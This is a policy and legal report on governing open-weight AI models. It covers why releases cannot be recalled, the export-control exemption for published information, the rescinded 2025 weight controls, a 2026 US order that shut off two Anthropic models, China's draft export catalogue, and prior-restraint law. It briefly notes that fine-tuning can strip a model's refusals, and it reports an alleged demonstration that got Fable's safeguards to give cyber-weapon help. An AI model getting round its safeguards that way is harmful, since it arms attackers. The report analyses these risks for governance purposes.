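# Governing open AI weights: lessons from rules for information and goods that cannot be taken back

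## Open weights and why a release cannot be undone

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model that anyone may download, run and modify. Its developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, usually as files on a public website. After that, nobody can take back the copies people have downloaded. A developer who later finds a dangerous flaw can replace the files on the website with better ones, but the old files keep working on every computer that holds them.

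Governments, scientists and manufacturers have faced versions of this problem before, with military know-how, software flaws, research on dangerous viruses and products that turned out to hurt people, and they made rules for each. Some of those rules may suit AI models, but telling which ones requires knowing fairly precisely what a publisher gives up when it releases weights.

### Weights, hosting and fine-tuning

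A language model is a very long calculation. The architecture fixes the order of the operations, and the weights are the numbers that go into them. The weights start out random. In training, a computer repeatedly runs text through the model, measures how badly the model predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Most of what that money buys is in the weights. Anyone who has the weights, the architecture, and a program to run them has the working model.

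Many developers never release their models' weights. They host the models on their own servers, and users send text over the internet and get text back. Some companies also let customers retrain a hosted model without giving them the weights, but this report is concerned with models whose weights outsiders can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) and Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models* rank Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Tencent's Hy4, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight models of late 2026. By these rankings, Amazon's Ergo is the best American open-weight model, and the strongest open-weight model overall is about three months behind the best hosted models.

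These models are easy to store but hard to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each and fit on an ordinary consumer hard drive. To run the model, though, a computer has to hold all the weights in fast memory at once. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an older and much smaller model, needs at least eight specialised processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which cost about $200,000 excluding the servers. Kimi K3.1 Pro has almost seven times as many weights, so in proportion it would need about 55 such processors, at a cost of roughly $1.4 million. Most people who want to run it will rent the hardware or pick a smaller model, and some small models run on a personal computer.

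Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new examples. It needs much less data and computing power than the original training, and Solaiman and colleagues describe shortcuts that reduce these requirements further. Fine-tuning is a major reason people want open weights. A hospital can adapt a model to its medical notes, and speakers of a small language can train it to use their language. But developers also use fine-tuning to make a model refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who has the weights can use it to remove those refusals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets unintentionally weakened a model's safeguards.

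People often call all of these models "open source", but most of their developers release less than the term implies. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) definition of open-source AI requires the weights, the full code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the required information about data. A few research projects release more, and Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) counts EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo among them. The distinction matters a lot to a scientist who wants to reproduce a model, but much less for control. The weights alone are enough to run and retrain a model, so keeping the data secret gives the developer no control over the copies.

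### Four abilities a publisher may lose

The developer of a hosted model handles every request to it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that the developer can therefore update safety filters, cut off a user, watch for patterns of abuse or shut the whole system down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that the developer can limit how fast anyone uses the model and investigate after abuse. It concludes that the developer loses all of these powers over any downloaded copy.

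A developer cannot undo a release because a weights file is a list of numbers with no connection back to the developer. Anyone who holds a copy loads it with their own software on their own machine. Even if the developer shipped a program that checked for permission before starting, the holder could delete the check or load the same numbers into a different program.

Four separate abilities are at stake:

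- getting copies back, so that the people who had them no longer do
- stopping further copying
- disabling copies that are in use
- repairing copies that are in use

A release is irrecoverable when the publisher can neither get the copies back nor disable or repair them. This definition excludes control over further copying because existing copies would still work even if the publisher stopped all new copying. Such control does affect how many people end up with a copy.

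Publishers of open weights keep some influence over copying and repair, which is easy to overestimate or underestimate. Large websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can and do delete them. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) records that Hugging Face removed models relating to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers such removals a significant barrier to casual misusers, but determined ones can still find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere.

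Licences give developers less control over released models than they appear to. Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended for anyone who used the model to train or improve another one, but the model still runs after the licence ends. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's models allegedly being used in Chinese military work, which the licence terms explicitly prohibited.

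The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues note that the update works only where downstream users choose to adopt it, whereas the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everybody. They also describe release as one-directional, since a developer can open a hosted model at any later date but cannot close an open one. Waiting therefore preserves both options, but it forgoes whatever good the model would have done in the meantime.

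### The same four abilities in other cases

Plenty of other things leave their maker's hands, and the pattern of what survives varies more than one might expect.

The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights, so it can fix the model or switch it off for everyone. Anthropic switched off two Claude models for everyone in June 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The only things the developer cannot take back are the answers the model has already given.

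A developer cannot take back leaked weights either. In early 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan as a torrent, a form of file sharing in which downloaders pass pieces to one another, so there is no central copy to delete. Meta had not agreed to this and could still object to websites that carried the file, but it had no more power over copies already made than if it had published the weights on purpose. A theft could be worse than a planned release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that stolen models will be more capable on average and will lack the precautions a developer might take before publishing. The report identified no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

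A published scientific paper cannot be taken back either. The journal can retract or correct it, which helps readers who see the notice, but they keep their copies and remember what they read. In one respect a paper poses less risk than a weights file, because the reader of a paper on a dangerous technique still has to understand it, find the materials and do the work. With weights, the model does a good part of the work once someone runs it.

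Disclosing a software flaw differs from the other cases because the flawed program can be changed, even though the information cannot be taken back. Once the program's maker issues a patch (a small corrective update) and a user installs it, the knowledge can no longer be used against that user's computer. So an irreversible release can still do little harm if the thing it endangers can be repaired. A general-purpose model has no single target of that kind. Someone might use it to write fraudulent emails or to look for weaknesses in a power company's network.

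Faulty physical goods are easier to contain because their owners cannot copy them. Once a manufacturer stops selling a faulty toaster, the number in circulation can only fall. Getting back the ones already sold is harder, since the manufacturer has to find the owners and the owners have to respond. An implanted medical device such as a pacemaker is far harder to retrieve, because removing it requires risky surgery. But the hospital knows who has one, the patient very much wants it to work, and a clinic can adjust many such devices from outside the body.

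| Case | Get copies back | Stop further copying | Disable copies in use | Repair copies in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | No copies have left | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open-weight model | No | Partly, through hosting sites | No | Only if the holder installs a new version |
| Leaked weights file | No | Partly, through hosting sites | No | Only if the holder installs a new version |
| Published paper | No | Partly, through the journal | No | Only if the reader sees the correction |
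| Disclosed software flaw | No | No | In effect, where users install the patch | Yes, by patching the flawed program |
| Sold appliance | If the owner responds | Yes | If the owner responds | If the owner responds |
| Implanted medical device | Only by surgery | Yes | Often, through a clinic | Often, through a clinic |

A pacemaker is harder to get back than a toaster but probably easier to repair, because somebody knows where it is and its owner wants it fixed.

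### Four older bodies of rules

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or foreign people. US rules generally exclude published information, meaning information that anyone may obtain and pass on, so it is unclear whether they apply to public weights.

Coordinated disclosure is a custom in which someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately, and tells the public only after the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. The delay gives the maker time to write a patch before attackers learn what to look for.

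Oversight of dual-use research covers work, mostly in biology, that is meant to do good but whose results could also be used to cause serious harm. Funders, research institutions and journals review some of it before the experiments begin or the results are published.

Product safety law distinguishes withdrawal, which stops further supply of a dangerous product, from recall, which retrieves, disables or corrects units that users already have. Both rely on records of who sold what to whom, and on public warnings where those records are incomplete.

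### When a mechanism carries over

AI developers have borrowed from these fields before, without much checking. In the debate over GPT-2, a text-writing model, both OpenAI and its critics argued from computer security and took for granted that the comparison held. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of the model for fear that people would mass-produce fake news with it. The company released them in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) report in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that two master's students rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that an attacker could do the same. One of them objected that software researchers often wait only about a month before going public, while OpenAI was waiting several.

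Shevlane and Dafoe looked at why openness about flaws works in software. A patch is often easy to write, sometimes within weeks, and it removes the flaw completely and spreads by automatic update. Attackers would quite likely have found the flaw anyway, so secrecy gives little protection. The case for openness is weaker where these conditions don't hold, even for ordinary locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any one of its normal keys. The only full remedy was to give up master keys, building by building, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Publishing uranium enrichment methods in the 1960s would have been even worse, because centrifuge plans do not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

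Their method suggests a test for the mechanisms discussed below. Each can work for open weights only if the condition that makes it work in its original field also holds for weights. There are five candidate conditions.

A recall notice can be sent only to holders who can be identified. Hugging Face had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, by its own figures (2026). *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the use of open models, relies on the site's aggregated public data on downloads and on models that others have built from each release. These totals indicate how popular a model is, but not who has it now, and they don't count copies passed from one hard drive to another.

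Some dangers have no easy remedy. Shevlane and Dafoe mention HIV, which had no vaccine when they wrote. They expected many misuses of AI to be harder to patch than software flaws because these misuses exploit human habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. With open weights, fixing the problem could mean changing the model or changing whatever it threatens, which are very different jobs for different people.

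A fix for an open-weight model works only if the people who hold copies install it. People install security patches because the flaw endangers them, but someone who has trained a model to drop its refusals has no reason to restore them.

Any rule that acts before a release has to reach the developers planning it. The cost of training helps by keeping the number of leading developers small, but a single government may not be able to regulate all of them. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese.

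**No equal substitute is available.** Holding back one model achieves little if people can download another that is just as good. The usual measure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. People disagree about how far to trust this measure. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should not justify publishing by saying that someone else is about to publish the same thing, and should instead ask what choice would be right for the whole field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises a related worry, that many releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk but together add a great deal.

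No mechanism needs all five conditions. A recall depends on finding the holders and having something to offer them. A review before publication needs neither, but depends on how many publishers there are and whether substitutes are lacking. A condition can also be met for some holders and not for others. A bank that runs an open-weight model in its customer service will probably read a security notice and install the new version, as it does with its other software. A fraudster with the same file will not, so notices and updates could work well for preventing accidents at the bank but do nothing about the fraud.

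## The export-control exemption for published information

An American company may need a government licence to send a controlled file to one customer abroad. It usually doesn't need one to post the same file on a public website for anyone to download, because export controls have an exemption for published information. The exemption makes good sense for textbooks but less sense for the weights of a powerful AI model.

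### How export licensing works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. These rules cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The State Department has separate rules for weapons. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, gives the statutory definition of "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item.

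An exporter first checks whether the EAR apply to the item at all. If they do, the exporter checks whether the item matches an entry on Commerce's control list and which countries that entry affects. Each entry has a code such as 4E091, where the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The exporter then checks whether a licence exception covers the sale and whether the buyer or the planned use triggers a separate requirement. An exporter who still needs a licence applies to BIS, which starts from a presumption of refusal for some items and countries.

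"Export" includes emailing a file abroad as well as shipping goods. It also includes sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export").

BIS can also require a licence at once by sending a single company a private letter, known as an "is informed" letter, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule.

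Export licensing depends on the exporter knowing who will receive the item, because BIS bases its decision on the buyer, the country and the use. Someone who posts a file on a website cannot identify any of these.

### What counts as published

An exporter first has to determine whether an item is "subject to the EAR". Published technology and software are not, so none of the later steps apply. BIS cannot send an "is informed" letter about them either, because those letters can cover only items subject to the EAR.

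The rule is section 734.7 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Clause (a), as printed in the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online copy of the code, covers unclassified technology or software "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". It then gives examples:

- subscriptions open to anyone who wants to buy the information
- libraries and other public collections
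- unlimited distribution at a conference, trade show or other event open to the interested public
- public dissemination in any form, including posting on a public website
- submitting a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or "some other representation of knowledge" to co-authors, journal editors, researchers or conference organisers, with the intention of making it public

Weights on a public Hugging Face page fit the fourth example well. The main doubt concerns licences, because many open-weight models come with terms of use, such as Meta's old ban on using Llama 2 to improve other models. But clause (a) is about restrictions on sharing the material, and a ban on certain uses leaves people free to share the file, so such a model probably still counts as published. A model does not count as published if the developer gives it only to approved applicants who must promise not to share it.

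On a literal reading, clause (a) covers even leaked material, because it does not require the owner to be the one who made it public. The first LLaMA weights would therefore have become "published" when a stranger posted them on 4chan, regardless of what Meta intended.

The fifth example lets scientists show work to colleagues before publication. A developer could try to rely on it when sharing weights with outside academics before a planned release. The developer would have to argue that a file of several trillion numbers is a representation of knowledge, which is at least debatable.

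Clauses (b) and (c) take some encryption software and some gun files back out of the exemption.

### The arms rules and the EU

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) have their own exemption for information in the "public domain", in section 120.34 of title 22. Many of its examples are similar, including bookshops, subscriptions, libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States. But its general category, public release in any form, applies only after the responsible government department has approved the release. So a person who posts controlled weapons data on a website cannot rely on the posting itself to make the release legal.

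General-purpose language models are not on the US munitions list, though a model built for a particular weapon might be. The ITAR matter here mostly because they show that an exemption for public information need not let the publisher alone decide what to release. But this gives the government a say before publication, which American courts dislike, especially since some have treated computer code as speech.

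The EU Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) is closer to the EAR. Its control list excludes technology and software "in the public domain", meaning available without restrictions on further dissemination, and the definition has no approval step. Copyright restrictions do not take an item out of the public domain, which helps developers of open weights, who normally keep the copyright and license the files. The exclusion does not cover a manuscript before publication, which is how the Dutch government came to demand an export licence for a paper on bird flu.

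### The argument for the exemption, and the hole in it

The argument for the exemption is that a licence protects security only by keeping an item away from somebody. Once the item is public, anybody can get it, including the people the licence was meant to stop, so requiring licences for further transfers would protect very little. It would also impose a heavy burden, because every teacher, librarian and website passing the material along would have to check who was receiving it. The burden on free speech is a further reason for the exemption, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the exemption as an expression of First Amendment values.

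The case for the exemption mostly holds for weights already on the internet. A foreign army can download them as easily as a student can, so requiring a licence for the file would stop nobody. The largest models need expensive hardware, so not everyone who downloads them can use them, but that is an argument for controlling chips.

The argument concerns information that is already public, but the exemption also protects the act of making it public. Suppose a company holds weights on the control list. It needs a licence to send them to one hospital in Brazil, and BIS can ask about the hospital's security. If the company posts the weights online instead, the hospital can get them without any review, and so can every intelligence service. The exemption therefore lets the publisher end the control by allowing the transfers that the control was meant to prevent.

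Companies that earn money from hosted models, such as Anthropic, are unlikely to publish their weights just to avoid licensing paperwork, because they would be giving their product away. This reasoning doesn't apply to companies that publish weights as their normal strategy. They never have to go through the licensing system, even though they aren't trying to evade it.

A stronger answer is that closing the gap means requiring permission to publish, and a government could misuse that power against far more than AI models. Whether the US Constitution would allow such a requirement is a separate question from whether one can be drafted, and BIS has already written rules of this kind for two types of file.

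### Encryption code and gun files

Under clause (b), published encryption software stays subject to the EAR unless it meets a further condition. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains why in a note to the control list, reprinted in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS controls encryption software for its "functional capacity" rather than any informational value, so it treats the software like a physical product when licensing exports.

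This is arguably even more true of weights. A programmer can read encryption source code and learn from it, but hardly anyone reads the numbers in a weights file, because people want the file so they can run the model.

The condition for freeing encryption code is mild, though. Section 742.15(b) lets a developer remove public source code from the EAR's control by emailing the government its web address. Once the source code qualifies, the public object code (the compiled version that a computer runs) is free as well. In March 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021) limited the email requirement to code that uses non-standard cryptography. Officials learn from the email where the code is, but they have no power to refuse. Developers could easily comply with a similar rule for weights,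 but unless they had to send the notice well before the release, officials would learn about a dangerous model at the same time as everybody else.

Clause (c) is much stricter. It keeps control over software or technology for making listed kinds of firearms, frames or receivers (the core part that holds a firearm's mechanism together), even after someone has posted it online. The clause applies only if the file is in an electronic format, such as G-code (the instructions that steer a machine tool), and is ready for insertion into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled milling machine or similar equipment. It does not cover a printed book about gunsmithing.

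The State Department's arms rules used to cover files for 3D-printing guns. In January 2020 the government moved many firearms to the Commerce Department's list, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) set out Commerce's side of the change. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued, and in March 2020 a federal judge blocked the transfer of the 3D-printing files. A notice in the Federal Register (2021) records that the block ended on 26 May 2021, after an appeals court overturned it, and International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction Over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021) reports that Commerce's control took effect that day.

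A weights file is like a file of G-code in that someone can load it into the right machine and use it without understanding it. BIS could therefore write a clause (d) for the weights of dangerous models without inventing a new legal idea. Defining what the clause covers would be harder. A receiver file makes a receiver, but the same weights can be used to translate a letter or look for security flaws in a bank's network, so the clause would need some test of how dangerous a model is.

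The gun clause gives the government a case against a person who posts a file, which may deter others, but like other rules about files, it does not delete copies that people have already downloaded. A similar clause for weights could also be most useful before the first upload.

### The 2025 control on closed weights

BIS issued its first control specifically for model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created entry 4E091, which covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. BIS used computation as a rough measure of capability and acknowledged that better measures might be developed.

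Exporters would have needed a licence for every country. BIS would have presumed approval for 18 partners, including Canada, Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, and refusal for all others. Companies based in the partner countries could often have used an exception if they kept the weights secure. The entry also covered models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. It did not restrict use of a hosted model over the internet.

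BIS said it was so strict because anyone can store and copy weights with basic computer equipment. A single diversion could therefore give a terrorist group permanent use of a model, and further copying would be difficult to stop. The same reasoning applies to an open release, yet the entry excluded published weights entirely.

BIS defended the exclusion partly on the evidence of the time. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also valued the uses of open models. Small companies had built many of the leading translation programs on open weights, and independent researchers used them to study safety and defences against cyberattacks. The agency concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and promised to keep watching. The gap between open and hosted models is now so small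 that the agency would find part of that judgement harder to repeat.

### How the threshold moved

Publishing a model's weights could also free closed models from control. Under a note to the entry, a closed model was not controlled if its developer had used fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the best published one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download. To keep the threshold predictable, the agency added that improvements in training methods should not lower it, so it could only rise as new models were published.

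An example shows the effect. BIS counts six operations per weight for each piece of training data: two when the model makes its prediction and four when the computer works out how to adjust the weights. Take an imaginary closed model A with 500 billion weights, trained on 40 trillion pieces of text:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

That is above 10^26, so the developer needs a licence to export A's weights. Suppose a competitor then publishes model B, which took 2 × 10^26 operations, and no published method could match it with fewer. The threshold rises to 2 × 10^26, and A's weights are no longer controlled, though A has not changed. Exporting the weights of a closed model C, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, still requires a licence.

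BIS also set a limit for people who fine-tune a published model and keep the result private. They could add up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. With B public, a quarter is 5 × 10^25, so a company is free to export the result if it fine-tunes B with 4 × 10^25 operations, but not if it uses 6 × 10^25.

C's developer then decides to publish it, which removes C from the control list. If C was also as efficient as published methods allow, the threshold for everyone else rises to 3 × 10^26.

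| Weights to export | Total operations | Before B is public | After B is public | After C is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, closed | 1.2 × 10^26 | Licence | No licence | No licence |
| Model C | 3 × 10^26 | Licence | Licence | No licence |
| B plus 4 × 10^25 of private fine-tuning | 2.4 × 10^26 | Licence | No licence | No licence |
| B plus 6 × 10^25 of private fine-tuning | 2.6 × 10^26 | Licence | Licence | No licence |

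"Licence" here leaves aside the exception for companies in partner countries.

The rules for counting operations also favoured published models. Developers often train a new model partly on text written by an older one. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished text from a single older model, the developer had to count the operations spent on writing that text. If the older model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent on training it. For example, a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would cross the threshold if a fifth of its training used unpublished text from a closed model trained with 5 × 10^25. If the same text came from an open-weight model, the new model would probably stay below the threshold.

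This export control took the substitute problem into account more openly than most rules do. But it also meant that a single open release anywhere, including in China, would loosen American control over American models of the same strength. The rule compared models by their average score on widely used benchmarks. A closed model could score slightly below the best open one on average and still be far better at, say, breaking into computers. It would then have been exempt even though the open model was no substitute for it at the task that mattered.

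BIS had given exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, the only American control written for model weights. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying it would have "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown describes what followed as a policy of not enforcing the rule, but either way it ended before anyone had to comply.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

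A year later the same administration applied export law to AI models far more drastically. On 2 June 2026 the president signed an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on releasing advanced models. On 12 June Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before making its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, available to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

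Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

The government and Anthropic gave very different accounts of the cause. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports the government's version from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and obtain help that amounted to a working cyber weapon. He said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method was narrow and consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities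 that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

When Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, lawyers could see that Commerce was relying on two provisions. One was a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was section 744.22 of the EAR, which concerns military intelligence services in a limited set of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown noted that using that section against every foreigner, regardless of country or purpose, was unprecedented.

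The bigger legal problem was that using a hosted model may not count as an "export", because the weights stay where they are. BIS had issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export when no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. The *Harvard Law Review* essay adds that BIS's rules on deemed exports leave out object code, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it.

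The government could have pointed out that access to a hosted model leaks some of its technology, because someone can train a new model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that each dangerous answer counts as "technology" because it is information needed to build or use a controlled item, such as a tool for cyberattacks. But the letter was about the models as a whole and named no such items.

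The *Harvard Law Review* essay also suggested that section 734.7 might exempt Fable from export controls as widely distributed software. That seems doubtful given the section's wording, because Anthropic had let the public use Fable without giving out copies of it.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that it asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction. Three days later Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again but did not restore access to Fable. On 30 June he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access the next day, as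 it announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Legion then dropped its case. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer, in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said the case was about whether an agency could "shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning, without evidence, and without process". The case left unresolved both that question and whether access to a hosted model is an export.

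The order succeeded as a means of control: two models used around the world went offline in an evening and returned when the government changed its mind. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export law, because they are the technology itself, but published weights are not subject to the EAR. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights a month earlier, the letter would have had no legal basis and no practical effect on the copies already downloaded. American export law is therefore strongest against models that their developers can switch off anyway.

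### China's draft catalogue

Most of the capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so Chinese export law may matter more for open weights than American law does. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of their catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. The draft adds 14 prohibited and 26 restricted technologies, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state-run newspaper Global Times. Of the 40, 23 are in AI and the rest are in solar power and biomedicine.

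The proposed bans depend largely on what data a model was trained on and what it is used for. They cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents used in national defence, central government functions or critical information networks. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software vulnerabilities. The American 10^26 threshold, by contrast, applied regardless of what a model was for. The Chinese approach targets the danger more directly, but officials would have to examine each model's training and abilities to apply it.

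According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying a model overseas if it contains restricted technology, but not access through an application programming interface (API), through which other companies' software uses a hosted model. Beijing thus sides with the Biden rule and against Lutnick's letter in treating only moving the model, not answering questions from abroad, as an export. This is the more sensible line for a government worried about losing control of a technology, because only moving the model is hard to undo.

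The ministries took comments on the draft catalogue until 15 November, but companies have had to register certain transfers in advance since 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). Advance registration resembles the American email about encryption code, except that officials hear about the transfer before it happens.

The implications for a Chinese developer that posts its weights for free are less clear. China's regulations define a technology export as a transfer abroad through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. A free download available worldwide does not obviously fit any of these, although officials could decide that releasing a model to foreign users is a form of cooperation or trade. The question matters now because Z.AI's GLM-5.3 became available for download around the time the draft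 came out. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine management of the technology trade, aimed at no particular country. If the ministries apply the revision to public weights, they could restrict the supply of open models far more than any American rule has so far, but they would have to act before each release.

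## Legal limits on forbidding publication in advance

Export rules can control open weights only before the first upload, so at some point an official has to forbid someone to publish. A government order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication is called a prior restraint. American courts dislike prior restraints more than almost any other limit on speech. They judge them under the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that bars laws abridging free speech. It is unsettled whether the amendment protects model weights, which can be a file of several trillion numbers.

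### What counts as a prior restraint

Suppose a company plans to publish the weights of a model that officials think could carry out cyberattacks. If a judge forbids publication or an agency refuses to license it, that is a prior restraint on whatever part of the release counts as speech.

The government could also wait until the company publishes and then prosecute, but it would have to convince a jury that the company had broken an existing law. The threat of prison also deters publication, so the practical difference from an injunction can be small. But a person charged under an unconstitutional law can challenge that law in court, whereas judges can usually punish someone for disobeying an injunction even if it is later found unconstitutional.

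An agency that funds a model can require a review before release as a condition of the grant. Courts allow such conditions more readily than direct bans on publication, because a developer who dislikes the terms can turn down the money. Most leading developers of open weights don't depend on American grants, so these conditions would not apply to them.

A duty to notify, like the email about encryption code, leaves the decision to publish with the publisher. Courts may still examine such duties as compelled speech. California's AB 2013 requires AI developers to publish information about their training data, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that on 4 March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law but warned that xAI might well win eventually. The case is on appeal. A duty to notify an agency privately would probably be easier to defend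 than a duty to tell the public.

### Irreversibility cuts both ways

The best argument for forbidding publication in advance is that published copies can't be recovered. But this also makes judges cautious, because the government has to predict a harm that hasn't happened, and if it wins, nobody may ever find out whether the prediction was right.

*New York Times v. United States* (1971) set a very high standard of proof for blocking publication in advance. The newspaper had begun printing a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, and the government said further instalments would damage diplomacy and endanger soldiers. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government had not met that standard. Justice Potter Stewart accepted that some of the documents should stay secret in the national interest, but he voted against the government because he could not say that disclosure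 would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation or its people.

Harm from an open-weight release would often be irreparable in Stewart's sense. It is much harder to show that the harm is direct and immediate, because it depends on a third party downloading the model and deciding to misuse it.

In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government did get an injunction. *The Progressive*, a magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. Unlike in 1971, the Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed injunctions. Judge Robert Warren granted one after comparing the two possible mistakes. Wrongly stopping the article would infringe the right to publish, but wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war.

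The order against Morland's article lasted about six months. During the case, a defence investigator found a report with bomb-design details on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. The government had declassified it by mistake. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained similar material. The government dropped the case the next day, and Morland's article came out in November. The order had held back one author while others published much the same thing, and no higher court ruled on Warren's reasoning.

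A federal appeals court made a similar calculation about gun files in 2016. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, had taken its files for 3D-printed guns offline in 2013 after a letter from the State Department, and it asked the court to let it post them while its lawsuit continued. The majority refused, reasoning that files posted in the meantime would never go away, so the damage to national security could be permanent while the company's loss of speech would be temporary. That loss lasted five years, until the government settled in 2018.

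So irreversibility has persuaded judges to keep things as they are while a case goes on, but neither case produced a final judgment that the government could ban the material permanently.

### Encryption code and gun files

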